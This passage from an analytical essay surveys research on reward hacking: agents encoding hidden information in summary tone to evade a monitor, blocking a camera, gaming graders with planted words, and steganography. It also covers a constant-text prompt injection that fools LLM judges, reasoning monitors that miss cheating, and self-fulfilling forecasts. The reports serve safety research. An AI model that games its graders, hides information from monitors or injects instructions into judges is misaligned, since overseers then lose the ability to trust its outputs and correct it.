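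In the second environment, the agent summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalized summaries that mentioned or hinted at nationality. Farquhar and colleagues generated the applications so that every Welsh applicant should be accepted and every English one rejected, while the applicant's cash flow indicated the right decision only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

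The ordinary agent scored well above 0.4, and the MONA agent scored about 0.4. The monitor found almost nothing in either case, with average penalties below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Farquhar and colleagues then changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply while the MONA agent's barely changed, which shows that the ordinary agent was using nationality. It had encoded the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. For one Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it reported "a very low debt-to-income ratio". When the same applicant was English, it reported "very little disposable income".

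Farquhar and colleagues also tested whether the two steps depended on each other by giving the summaries to an untrained copy of Gemini and letting it make the decisions. Early in training, the ordinary agent relied mostly on a tone that the untrained copy would also respond to. Later, the agent became better than the copy at reading the agent's summaries, so the two steps had come to work together.

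The loan experiment shows that ordinary training can produce hidden coordination between steps, but not that the monitor's rule caused it, even though the agent seems to be getting around that rule. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the agent earned a reward for mentioning nationality. It still hid the information in the tone. The researchers suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

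The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per move. The designers want it to push in only one box, and the episode ends when the camera sees a box go in. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in both. Farquhar and colleagues calculated the best behavior for agents that optimized over horizons from one step to all fifty. With accurate approval, the one-step agent pushed in a single box, while agents with long horizons blocked the camera.

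They then repeated the comparison with neural networks. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final figures from their released data. The ordinary agent hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases and did what the designers wanted in 7.7%, while the MONA agent hacked it in none and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath mainly confirmed these figures from the original files, so this is not an independent replication of the neural network result.

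Farquhar and colleagues tested whether MONA agents avoid the hack only because they never discover it. They started MONA training from a network that always blocked the camera, and it learned to stop. But the approval in this environment came from a policy that already did the task in the intended way, so the overseer in effect knew the answer. An overseer for a hard real task would know much less.

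### When approval depends on outcomes

MONA's protection disappears if the approval depends on what happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues showed this with the loan applications. They had a frozen copy of the model, which training no longer changed, make a loan decision from each summary, and they used the score for that decision as the summary's approval. Training was still myopic, since the agent received only one reward for each summary. Yet the agent quickly learned to encode nationality in the tone again, because the tone affected the frozen model's decision.

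The control-incentive test explains the result, because a chain now runs from the choice of summary through the summary and the loan decision to the approval, which is a utility. Theorem 3.1 still holds, but it applies to a diagram in which the approval depends only on the current state, not on later results. A developer who checks only whether $\gamma$ is 0 would miss this difference.

Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to produce approval. In the most restrictive, the overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves and approves an action if it would help them do so. In a less restrictive version, the overseer estimates how useful the action will be if the agent carries on. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to often be the right choice. Less restrictive still, the overseer might finish the task in a simulator or let the agent finish it there. At the far end of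 the range, the overseer plays out the task in the real environment and copies the resulting rewards, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. Safety should fall as approval depends more on results, but nobody has yet tested the whole range in a realistic setting.

### Behavior that past outcomes selected

Training can rank actions by their outcomes even if the trained model doesn't, as with the Pong player that may only repeat winning moves. Yudkowsky finds the same pseudoconsequentialism in animals. He says it is roughly true that spiders weave webs because the webs will catch prey. Natural selection favored spiders whose webs had worked, and the spider needn't predict anything about flies. A rat that has learned a maze likewise repeats the turns that led to food.

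A learned exploit can work in the same way. In the loan experiment, training strengthened certain ways of writing because good scores followed. When the model wrote a gloomy summary for an English applicant, it didn't have to predict that it would later cite the gloom as a reason to reject her. The coding agent also didn't have to work out each time that ten copies of a trivial test would be easy to pass. The model may have made such forecasts, but the training results would look the same if it hadn't.

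A model can use a loophole without ranking options by their consequences if training did that ranking beforehand. The claim that only a system which ranks by consequences has a reason to look for loopholes is therefore more defensible when applied to the whole process that produced the behavior, leaving aside graders that a model can game directly. If a system keeps using workarounds that serve a result, and does so more often than the people it imitates would, something probably selected for that result. It could have been the model, its training or the code around it.

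Training can also replace a blocked exploit with a similar one without any model planning it. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to selecting for antibiotic-resistant bacteria. No bacterium plans to survive the drug, but the resistant ones multiply. In their hypothetical example, an agent trained to make money discovers that it can send phishing emails with malicious code. If a scanner flags the code and the developers include its warnings in the reward, further training may reinforce compressing the code in a way that the scanner misses.

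The timing of a rule therefore matters. If developers forbid a trick during outcome-based training, the training itself can find the nearest unblocked strategy. If they forbid it only after training, a model that doesn't forecast can fall back on other learned habits but cannot work out a new exploit by predicting what would succeed. A model that ranks options by their consequences can work one out in either case.

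One way to tell the two apart is to change which actions work. Suppose a coding model regularly adds special cases for the inputs in visible tests. Its developers could tell it truthfully that only hidden tests with other inputs will count. A model that chose special cases for their predicted effect on the score should stop, while one repeating a habit might continue. The experiment isn't decisive, because training may have included hidden tests and taught the model a separate habit for them. An exploit that works only in an unfamiliar environment would be better evidence that the model forecasts consequences, if the developers could be sure nothing like it had appeared in training.

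Myopic training removes one reason for a model to plan ahead, but the model may still do so. Farquhar and colleagues note that a model might pursue reward hacks because of a "character" its developers instilled by other means.

Chance is another obstacle to a guarantee, since an action that looks best in the short term may happen to set up a later exploit. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead gets a total of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead gets −91. Short-sighted agents can therefore reach results by chance that longer planning misses, including bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than deliberate search, which seems right, because long exploits should rarely succeed by luck.

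### Hard cases

A judge who estimates the future usefulness of a reply ranks by consequences, but the model that learns from the judge may not. The model's reward depends on what the judge expects, so a clever plan that the judge doesn't understand earns no extra reward. Preference tuning works this way when judges rate single replies and never see what follows. If they rate a whole conversation and training passes the rating back to every reply, an early reply can be rewarded for steering the user toward a later one, and the objective then ranks by consequences.

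A judge who accurately forecasts a flawed reward may approve of a hack. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best behavior for the original reward when approval is ideal, meaning that it exactly equals the future reward that the best possible behavior would earn. They present this as evidence that the method can perform well, but it also means that MONA can find a hack if the original reward is flawed. In Camera Dropbox, a judge who perfectly forecast the flawed reward would approve of blocking the camera. The control-incentive test wouldn't reveal this problem, because a forecast depends only on the present state and action, even when it matches the future exactly.

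The judge's own standards are therefore part of what keeps such a system from learning hacks. A human overseer who sees that a plan involves blocking the camera can refuse to approve it, however much reward it would earn. Farquhar and colleagues' example of a prediction market shows how this safeguard can fail. Traders might notice that a loan summary hides the applicant's nationality, correctly predict a high score and bid the summary up. An overseer who relied on the market price would then unknowingly reward the trick.

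Developers can produce step scores automatically by training a grader on final results. From each step of a solution, they run a model to the end several times, record how often it gets the right answer, and train the grader to predict that share. The grader evaluates only the current step, but its scores are learned estimates of results, so training against them indirectly ranks actions by their consequences. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues do not let MONA's approval include step scores that depend on observed results.

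A grader that has stopped learning is less flexible than the results it learned from, so it may not reward a new exploit because it doesn't recognize the exploit as useful. But it may also make mistakes that a model can learn to exploit. Heath tried a learned grader in Camera Dropbox, using one classifier to estimate the chance that an action belonged to the intended behavior and another to estimate the chance that it belonged to the hack. The reward was the difference between the two estimates. In the best run, the agent never hacked the reward, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

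That result is weak evidence on whether learned approval is safe. Heath's run used 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and he points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to hack. His design also needed someone to label the hack as undesirable beforehand, while MONA is meant for cases where the overseer cannot recognize the hack.

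Next-token pretraining uses a local criterion, even though it adds up a score for every token in a document, much as ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards. The document already exists, and after each prediction the model continues from the real text, whatever it predicted. Predicting one word instead of another therefore doesn't make later words any easier to predict, so the model gets no credit for steering the text. This holds as long as the documents don't themselves respond to the model's predictions.

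The model can still learn a lot about where a text is going. When a writer promises two reasons, two reasons usually follow, and a good predictor has to keep track of that. Training also shapes the model's internal calculations at one point in the text to help with later predictions. Farquhar and colleagues cite such models' coherent paragraphs as an example of long-range behavior from short-sighted training. The coherence shows that the model has learned how texts unfold, but not that it picks words for their effects.

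Outcome-based reinforcement learning replaces the local criterion with a ranking by consequences, because each token gets credit for what came after it. The network's architecture stays the same, and the model still produces one token at a time.

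## Gaming a grader that scores one output at a time

A local criterion may contain mistakes, and an output can score highly because of one. If training finds such outputs, a system can gain from a loophole without ranking anything by its consequences.

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, planted a mistake of this kind to see how quickly models would learn it. They trained two versions of the language model Llama-3.1-8B on everyday chat requests, one that wrote out its reasoning before responding and one that responded directly. A reward model scored each response, and the researchers added 6.81 points, half a standard deviation of the usual scores, to any response containing the word "absolutely". The table gives the share of responses that contained the word.

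| Training step | Model that responds directly | Model that reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

In the main training runs, the model wrote eight responses to each request, and training made those that scored above the group's average more probable and the rest less probable. A model that uses the word in 3% of its responses will use it at least once in about 22% of such groups (1 − 0.97⁸). In those groups, a response with the word usually scores higher than a similar one without it, so the word becomes more common. It then appears in more groups, and its spread accelerates. The model doesn't have to predict what a reader will do with the word, or know that the bonus exists.

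The model that reasoned before answering picked up the word sooner, although it used it less at the start. Bhaskar and colleagues give only one series of figures for each model, so part of the gap may be due to chance. Reasoning wasn't necessary, since the direct model reached 95% without it.

The researchers also looked for exploits that nobody had planted, by comparing the models before and after ordinary training with the reward model. Both models' responses grew by nearly 170 words. The direct model added about seven bullet points per response and the reasoning model about three. Self-praise, such as calling a response comprehensive, became more common by 11 percentage points in the direct model and 22 in the reasoning model. Longer answers and lists may be real improvements, but self-praise is harder to defend. Both models also ended more responses by offering to continue the conversation.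 The reward model scored each response alone, so training gave no credit for the user's reply, even though these offers look like attempts to keep the user talking.

### Hackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal definition of a score that training can exploit. They call the score used in training a proxy for the true reward. A policy $\pi$ is a way of choosing actions, and $J(\pi)$ is the total reward it earns on average. If $J_1$ uses the true reward and $J_2$ uses the proxy, the pair is hackable when there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

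$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Moving from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. The definition applies to any search that tends toward higher proxy scores, including ordinary neural network training, so it doesn't require a system that plans.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true value of 1. If the robot picks a set of rooms to clean, a proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no set has a higher proxy score but a lower true value than another. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though its true value is lower.

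The safe proxy stops being safe once the robot can also act at random. Skalse and colleagues proved that when all policies are allowed, including random ones, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does, apart from the trivial case where one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The proof makes no assumption about how actions affect later states, so it also covers a model that answers one request at a time and whose answers don't affect later requests.

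In an invented example, a request has three possible answers with true values of 1, 0.6 and 0, and a grader scores them 1, 0.5 and 0. The grader ranks the answers correctly but can still favor the worse of two models. A model that gives the best answer 55% of the time and the worst one otherwise averages 0.55 on both scales. A model that always gives the middle answer has a true average of 0.6 but gets only 0.5 from the grader. With a single request, each average is a sum $\sum_y p(y)\,r(y)$, where $p(y)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ and $r(y)$ is that answer's score. Two sets of scores rank all possible models the same way only if one set is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant.

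The result still holds if the policies are restricted to those that nearly maximize the proxy, or to those that are nearly deterministic. But if the set of policies is finite, there is always some unhackable proxy that isn't just a copy of the true reward. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers have to limit the available policies, limit the optimization, or use methods that don't optimize a reward.

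The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because its definition of hackable counts any disagreement, however small. The three-answer grader meets that definition, but nobody would call it badly broken. Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) proposes a looser test. It considers proxies that correlate with the true reward under some base policy, such as typical human driving, and counts such a proxy as hackable only if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the base policy. The three-answer grader passes this test because the policy that maximizes its score always gives the best answer. A theorem in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) shows that rewards repaired by the paper's method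 can't be hacked in this looser sense. So no general guarantee in the strict sense is possible for an imperfect local grader, but we need experiments to find out how much damage its errors do.

### Hidden pictures and a constant answer

CycleGAN, a 2017 system that translates between two kinds of image, is an early example of a network exploiting its score. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network turned photographs into maps, and another turned the maps back into photographs. Training rewarded realistic maps and accurate reconstructions. An ordinary map doesn't record the color of a roof or the position of every tree, so it doesn't contain enough information to recover the photograph. CycleGAN still recovered it almost perfectly, including a pattern of black dots on a roof that looked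 solid gray in the map.

The first network had hidden the missing details in faint variations between the map's pixels. When Chu and colleagues added noise of about 3 levels on a 256-level brightness scale, the reconstruction changed about as much as it did with any larger amount of noise. Saving the map as a JPEG destroyed the reconstruction. They also edited a tree into a photograph in two different places and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, the photograph reconstructed from it contained both trees.

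Whether CycleGAN's score is local depends on what counts as the output. If the output is the map, its score depends partly on what the second network does with it afterwards. If the two networks are one system that takes in a photograph and returns a map and a copy of the photograph, the score depends only on the input and the output. Either way, the networks only transformed images, and gradient training found the code without anyone planning it.

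Text that answers nothing can also earn top scores from an AI judge. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested a program that returned the same text for every request. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses GPT-4 to compare a system's responses to 805 requests with those of a reference model. The constant text had a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified entry from a real model. It also scored 83.0 on the Arena-Hard-Auto benchmark and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

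The text imitated the layout of the judge's own instructions. It contained an instruction to ignore the answers above, a fake request to output nothing, and two empty answers. GPT-4 tended to pick the first of two identical answers, and Zheng and colleagues had labeled the answers so that this choice counted as a win. This handwritten version reached a 76.8% win rate. They then added a prefix and improved it by random search, changing words or parts of words, querying the judge, and keeping the changes that helped. Against a smaller judge, Llama-3-8B, the handwritten text won 2.9% of comparisons, and random search raised this to 95.4%.

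Ordinary persuasion didn't work on GPT-4. Text claiming that the response deserved a high rating won less than 1% of comparisons.

The experiment shows that a judge can make very large errors and that a search that makes no forecasts can exploit them. It doesn't show that a model in training would discover the fake layout, because people designed it. A model in training starts from ordinary answers, so it will more easily find exploits close to what it already writes.

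Two experiments from 2026 fit that expectation. In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of math, code, translation and chat. Two of the math datasets required different formats for the final answer, but with each of three standard reward models, the trained model used the same format for both. Its score on one dataset, GSM8K, fell from 32% to zero, while its score on the other rose from 20% to between 36% and 73%. The model could probably still solve the GSM8K problems. Feng and colleagues call this format hacking, though the reward models may have scored both formats equally, which would have let training drift toward either one. They also found that training with GPT-5 as the judge made outputs at least 30% longer than training that relied partly on fixed rules.

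Creative writing leaves more room for a judge's errors. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, trained Qwen3-4B to write stories that an AI judge scored against a fixed list of criteria, or rubric. The training reward rose almost to its maximum, but the model's win rate against its original version did not steadily improve. Its stories repeated phrases more often, and a few contained stray words in other languages. When Motwani and colleagues trained models on a single criterion, such as plot coherence, the models kept improving on that criterion, but overall story quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined.

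### What happens when developers fix the grader

If a local grader can have loopholes, closing one might lead training to a similar one, as in the nearest-unblocked-strategy effect. A standard result about reinforcement learning gives a first estimate. Developers often penalize a model for moving too far from the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with a number $\beta$ that sets the strength of the penalty. As Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, explain, the best policy under such a penalty gives output $y$ for prompt $x$ a probability

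$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Outputs with the same reward keep their original odds relative to each other. So if developers make the grader reject an exploit, the exploit's share goes mostly to the outputs the grader still accepts, in proportion to how often the original model produced them. The imitator of engineers redistributed its choices in the same way after the ban on editing tests.

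Suppose the original model gives a correct answer 40% of the time, exploit A 5% and exploit B 1%, and the grader accepts all three. With a weak penalty, training raises these shares to about 87%, 11% and 2%. If A is then blocked, B stays at about 2%. But if the task is so hard that the original model is correct only 1% of the time, and the exploit rates are unchanged, training raises A to 71% and B to 14%, and blocking A raises B to 50%. By this estimate, when honest success is rare, blocking one exploit makes another common, whether or not the two are similar.

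Real training departs from the formula because a network uses the same parameters for every prompt. Rewarding a wrong answer on one problem can therefore make it more likely on others, and rejecting it can make it less likely. Li and colleagues studied this in a tiny model with 101,706 parameters, which solved 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, their grader accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of the accepted answers were wrong. Training cut this share to 2.5% when each wrong answer was accepted for only one problem. When the same wrong answer was accepted for every problem, the share ended at 16% on average, with large differences between runs, and faster training increased it by about 60 percentage points.

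They then compared two ways of fixing a grader that accepted the same wrong answer on every problem, plus a different wrong answer for each problem. One fix removed the shared answer, and the other removed all the separate ones, so both removed the same number of errors. After training, the model was right 98.7% of the time with the first fix and 90.9% with the second. With faster training, the gap grew to 38 percentage points. The grader's reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so a developer watching only the reward would have missed the difference.

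The remaining loophole can therefore undo much of a fix's benefit, especially if it works on many problems. But Li and colleagues planted both kinds of wrong answer in the model and fixed the grader before reinforcement learning began. Their model didn't have to discover a replacement exploit, and its wrong answers were arbitrary two-digit strings, so the experiment doesn't test whether a replacement will resemble the blocked exploit.

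Motwani and colleagues changed the grader during training. They added a new criterion every 100 steps and had the judge compare stories in pairs instead of giving each an absolute score. The model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps, and human annotators preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

The new criteria may account for only part of the improvement. On one story benchmark, the full method won 73.9% of comparisons with the original model, and pairwise judging with a fixed rubric won 69.6%. With absolute scores, the new criteria won 55.7% and the fixed rubric won 57.5%. The new criteria helped more on health questions, where they improved scores by 13.4% without pairwise judging, compared with 8.3% for the fixed rubric. These figures measure quality, so they don't show whether a similar exploit replaced each old one.

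Sometimes a fix doesn't block the exploit. Zheng and colleagues tried keeping the judge's exact instructions secret and giving an attacker only reworded versions. Text they optimized on those versions still won 92.1% of comparisons when a Llama judge used the real instructions. A filter for improbable text also didn't reliably catch the handwritten attack.

A shift to another kind of exploit is easier to see in agents that can act. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), increasingly strict instructions cut attempts to cheat on hacking challenges from 33.0% of tasks to 8.5%, and the remaining attempts shifted from web searches toward probing the test infrastructure. For local graders, the evidence supports a weaker claim, that training can shift the model to other outputs that it already produces and the grader accepts.

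### A broad and a narrow reading

Whether these cases count as loophole-seeking depends on what counts as a result. On a broad reading, an undeserved high score is a result, and any search against a criterion can reach it by a route the rules don't cover. On this reading, the captioning program that replaces "dog" with "puppy" is a simple loophole-seeker. This fits Arbital's original account, which allowed for "some other search" besides consequentialism.

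On a narrow reading, the result has to be something in the world beyond the output and its score, such as a passing test run or a sale. A model that learns to write "absolutely" isn't steering toward such a result. It has picked up a bad habit that a faulty grader rewarded, and the developers' mistake is more like a misprint in an answer key than a loophole in a law.

Skalse and colleagues discuss a related distinction between gaming a reward and tampering with the process that produces it, for instance by altering a sensor. They find the distinction imprecise, because a reward function could in principle forbid tampering if the state of the environment records its effects. Zheng and colleagues' constant text is also hard to classify, because it is only an output but works by making the judge read a fake request in place of the real one.

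The broad reading fits the argument as stated better. According to the argument, a system has an incentive to find a loophole whenever finding it would raise the system's score, and the bonus for "absolutely" did raise the score. The claim that only ranking by consequences creates such an incentive is therefore false. The narrow reading, that only systems which rank by consequences look for loopholes that lead to results in the world, is easier to defend. But it is nearly true by definition, and it gives no assurance that a system with a local grader will produce good or honest outputs.

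The narrow reading does identify a difference in likely harm. Most of the exploits above made text worse but not dangerous. Training did not reinforce them for their effects on readers, so it created no pressure to develop them into the longer schemes that a ranking by consequences can reward.

But an exploit can cause harm even when harm isn't its purpose. If a grader favors confident medical advice, training may reinforce false advice that patients then follow. Human raters are local graders too, and flattery can raise the scores they give. A text like the one Zheng and colleagues wrote could also do more damage if the judge were choosing code to install instead of ranking chatbots. People who prefer the broad reading can fairly point out that calling such cases mere grading errors makes it easy to underestimate them.

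Some exploits of local graders are much harder to detect than others. Anyone can count the word "absolutely", and a human reader would see at once that the constant text doesn't answer the question. But the details in CycleGAN's maps were invisible until Chu and colleagues amplified the contrast. A successful exploit raises the training reward, so developers need a separate check that makes different mistakes from the grader.

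Reading a model's written reasoning may not be enough to catch it exploiting a loophole. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained models with a math grader that accepted any negative number as correct. Some models learned to write normal-looking reasoning and then put a minus sign in front of the answer. An AI monitor that read the reasoning often missed this. The researchers caught more cases by cutting the reasoning short and forcing an early answer, because a model using a loophole can earn the reward before it has solved the problem.

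Loopholes that involve actions often leave more evidence, such as an edited file or a search query in a log. But a system that ranks options by their consequences may gain from hiding that evidence if discovery would prevent the result it scores highly. A model trained only against a local grader has no comparable incentive to deceive anyone except the grader, so an independent check has a better chance of catching its exploits. That advantage weakens if developers add the check to the training reward, because outputs that fool both will then score highest.

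## When an accurate prediction changes what it predicts

Even a grader that makes no mistakes can reward a system for its effects on the world if the system's output changes what is being graded. The argument about loopholes assumes that a system ranked by accuracy gains nothing when one outcome happens rather than another. That holds for questions about last year's rainfall, but it can fail when people read a forecast and act on it.

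The LessWrong entry *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* distinguishes prophecies that make themselves more likely to come true from those that make themselves less likely to. A prediction of a bank run can be the first kind, because depositors who expect a run withdraw their money, and if enough of them do so, they cause the run.

### Three forecasts that would each come true

Suppose that a newspaper prints the probability $p$ that a bank will suffer a run this month. Depositors read it, and the chance of a run then becomes

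$$f(p) = p - (p-0.05)(p-0.40)(p-0.98)$$

A forecast $p$ is a fixed point if $f(p) = p$, meaning it is still correct after people have reacted to it. This bank has three fixed points. If the newspaper prints 0.05, few depositors worry and the chance of a run is 5%. If it prints 0.40, the chance is 40%. If it prints 0.98, nearly everyone rushes to withdraw and the chance is 98%. The example is adapted from *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), where the fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9.

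All three forecasts are honest, but they don't get the same score. A common score is the squared error, which is $(1-p)^2$ if the run happens and $p^2$ if it doesn't. At a fixed point, its expected value is $p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$.

| Printed forecast | Chance of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.0475 |
| 0.40 | 40% | 0.24 |
| 0.98 | 98% | 0.0196 |

If developers keep whichever system has the lowest error on events after publication, they will favor the one that causes the run. Its error is lower only because its outcome is closer to certain, not because the scoring rule favors bank runs. If the fixed points were 0.02 and 0.90, the calm forecast would have had the lower error.

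For any forecast, fixed point or not, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$(p - f(p))^2 + f(p)\,(1 - f(p))$$

The first part measures how far the forecast is from the truth, and the second measures how uncertain the event is. Usually a forecaster can reduce only the first. Here both depend on $p$, so a slightly false forecast can score better by making the event more predictable. Printing 1 makes the run 98.9% likely and has an expected error of 0.0114, which is lower than that of any of the three honest forecasts.

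Oesterheld and colleagues show that when a forecast can influence the outcome, the best-scoring forecast is usually not a fixed point (a forecast that is still accurate after it has had its influence). They study proper scoring rules, which give an honest report the best expected score if the report doesn't affect the outcome. For every strictly proper rule, they constructed a case in which the only fixed point is not the best-scoring forecast. They also proved that, under fairly mild conditions on how the world responds, a best-scoring forecast strictly between the extremes is almost never a fixed point. In their simulations, errors above 5 to 10% were common. For yes-or-no questions where the forecast's influence is bounded, a suitable scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to a fixed point, but no rule can do this when there are more than two outcomes.

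By contrast, a model fitted to past records outputs 0.10 if banks like this one suffered a run in one month out of ten. Those records don't change when depositors read the newspaper, so training gives the model no credit for causing a run, though it may still cause one by accident.

### Stable and optimal predictions

Many developers retrain their models on new data, which the old model may have influenced. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) analyzed the effects of such retraining in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences its target. For example, a lender that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

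"Performative Prediction" distinguishes two goals that coincide in ordinary machine learning. A performatively stable model has the lowest error of any model on the data that appear after its release. A performatively optimal model has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data that its own release would produce.

Their example is a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. For one type of coin, the model announces a chance of heads of $\tfrac12 + \theta$, and the true chance is $\tfrac12 + \mu + \varepsilon\theta$, where $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the influence. The stable choice of $\theta$ is $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal choice is $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. With $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ both set to 0.2, the results are:

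| Model | Announced chance | True chance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its influence | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.183 |

The optimal model scores best but is the furthest from the truth. Its exaggerated predictions make the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict.

Retraining leads to the stable model instead. The developers announce 0.70, observe 0.74, announce that, observe 0.748, and approach 0.75. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the loss function is suitably curved and the data don't respond too strongly to changes in the model. The bank run example violates the second condition, because near 0.40 a small rise in the forecast produces a larger rise in the chance of a run. A newspaper that kept updating its forecast on the results would drift up to 0.98 if it started at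 0.50 and down to 0.05 if it started at 0.30.

Retraining can therefore end in a run even if no step rewards a model for causing one. A calibration check would not reveal a problem, since events forecast at 98% would happen 98% of the time. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that developers can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently, even when the forecasts shape the outcomes, but adds that these forecasts are not always desirable.

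### Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski brought the problem to a wider audience in AI alignment with *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a short story he posted on LessWrong in October 2019. In the story, a forecasting system meant only to be accurate ends up interfering with the world. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)*, a later forum post, lists the story's worries: stocks rise because the system predicts they will, many people vote according to its predictions, and the system may nudge the world toward being easier to predict.

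Two days after the story appeared, John_Maxwell (2019) replied in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* that ordinary training wouldn't produce this behavior. Maxwell gives the example of a stock analyst who believes a company is overvalued. Before publishing, she realizes that her column would make investors sell, so the stock would no longer be overvalued. She then looks for a column that would still be true after people had read it. Maxwell points out that this search for a fixed point is an extra step, which a plain predictive model lacks. The model might have information that some forecasting system exists and influences events, without representing that system as itself.

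In the comments, Lukas Finnveden agreed as long as the system learns from a fixed set of past situations and outcomes. But developers might instead have it predict the future, wait to see what happens, and train it on the result. Models that find fixed points would then do better because their predictions come true. The developers might think they were still doing ordinary supervised learning when their method had become closer to reinforcement learning. Maxwell replied that he did not have this design in mind, which resolves much of the disagreement.

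Some of it remains, because a system can settle on self-fulfilling predictions without searching for them. Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, described a system that predicts whether A or B will happen each round. A prediction of A comes true 99% of the time, and a prediction of B always comes true. The system assumes that its predictions have no effect, estimates how often each outcome occurs, and predicts each one at that rate. If it starts by predicting B half the time, B happens in 50.5% of rounds, so the system raises its estimate and predicts B more often, which makes B more common still. Eventually it always predicts B. Anyone who looked only at the result might think it preferred B, even though it never compared the two futures.

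### Experiments on hidden incentives

Finnveden's distinction implies that the same learner should behave differently once something selects it for live results. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in small artificial environments in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in the data that the system itself causes. An incentive is hidden if the system could score higher through some behavior but its learning method doesn't lead it to that behavior.

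In the first test, a model predicted two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best prediction for both was zero. But if the model predicted more than 0.5 for the first number, the second became less variable in the next round and therefore easier to predict. Models trained with ordinary gradient descent did not learn to exploit this. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many models in parallel and regularly overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, models often sacrificed accuracy on the first number to make the second easier to predict.

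The second test was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. An agent that cooperates loses half a point now and gains one point in the next round. The agent's training counted only the immediate reward, so it should always have defected. Population-based training again often produced cooperation, because the selection step depended on benefits that the agent's own training did not count.

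One standard method, Q-learning, failed the second test even without a population. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. The agent usually repeated its last move, so when it cooperated, it tended to receive the point earned by cooperating in the previous round. This distorted its estimate of each move's value. A discount factor of zero therefore does not guarantee short-sighted behavior, even when nothing outside the learner selects for long-term results.

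Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender trained to predict clicks. Showing an article made users more interested in its topic and affected how often that type of user came back. Over 20 trials, selecting for accuracy with population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only in models with an accuracy above 60%. Users would have changed somewhat with any recommender, because the researchers built that into the environment.

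The researchers tried to remove the incentive by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefits of one learner's influence went to another. This worked well in the two small tests, although with one combination of settings cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time. It didn't work in the recommender.

These experiments are simple by design and don't show how often deployed systems behave this way, but they show how a system that only makes predictions could come to exploit a loophole. Suppose the newspaper bans forecasts of bank runs, but its system still forecasts credit ratings and share prices. If live accuracy determines which version of the system is kept, a version that forecasts a downgrade, which no rule about bank runs would cover, could cause the same run and make next week's share price easy to predict.

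### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

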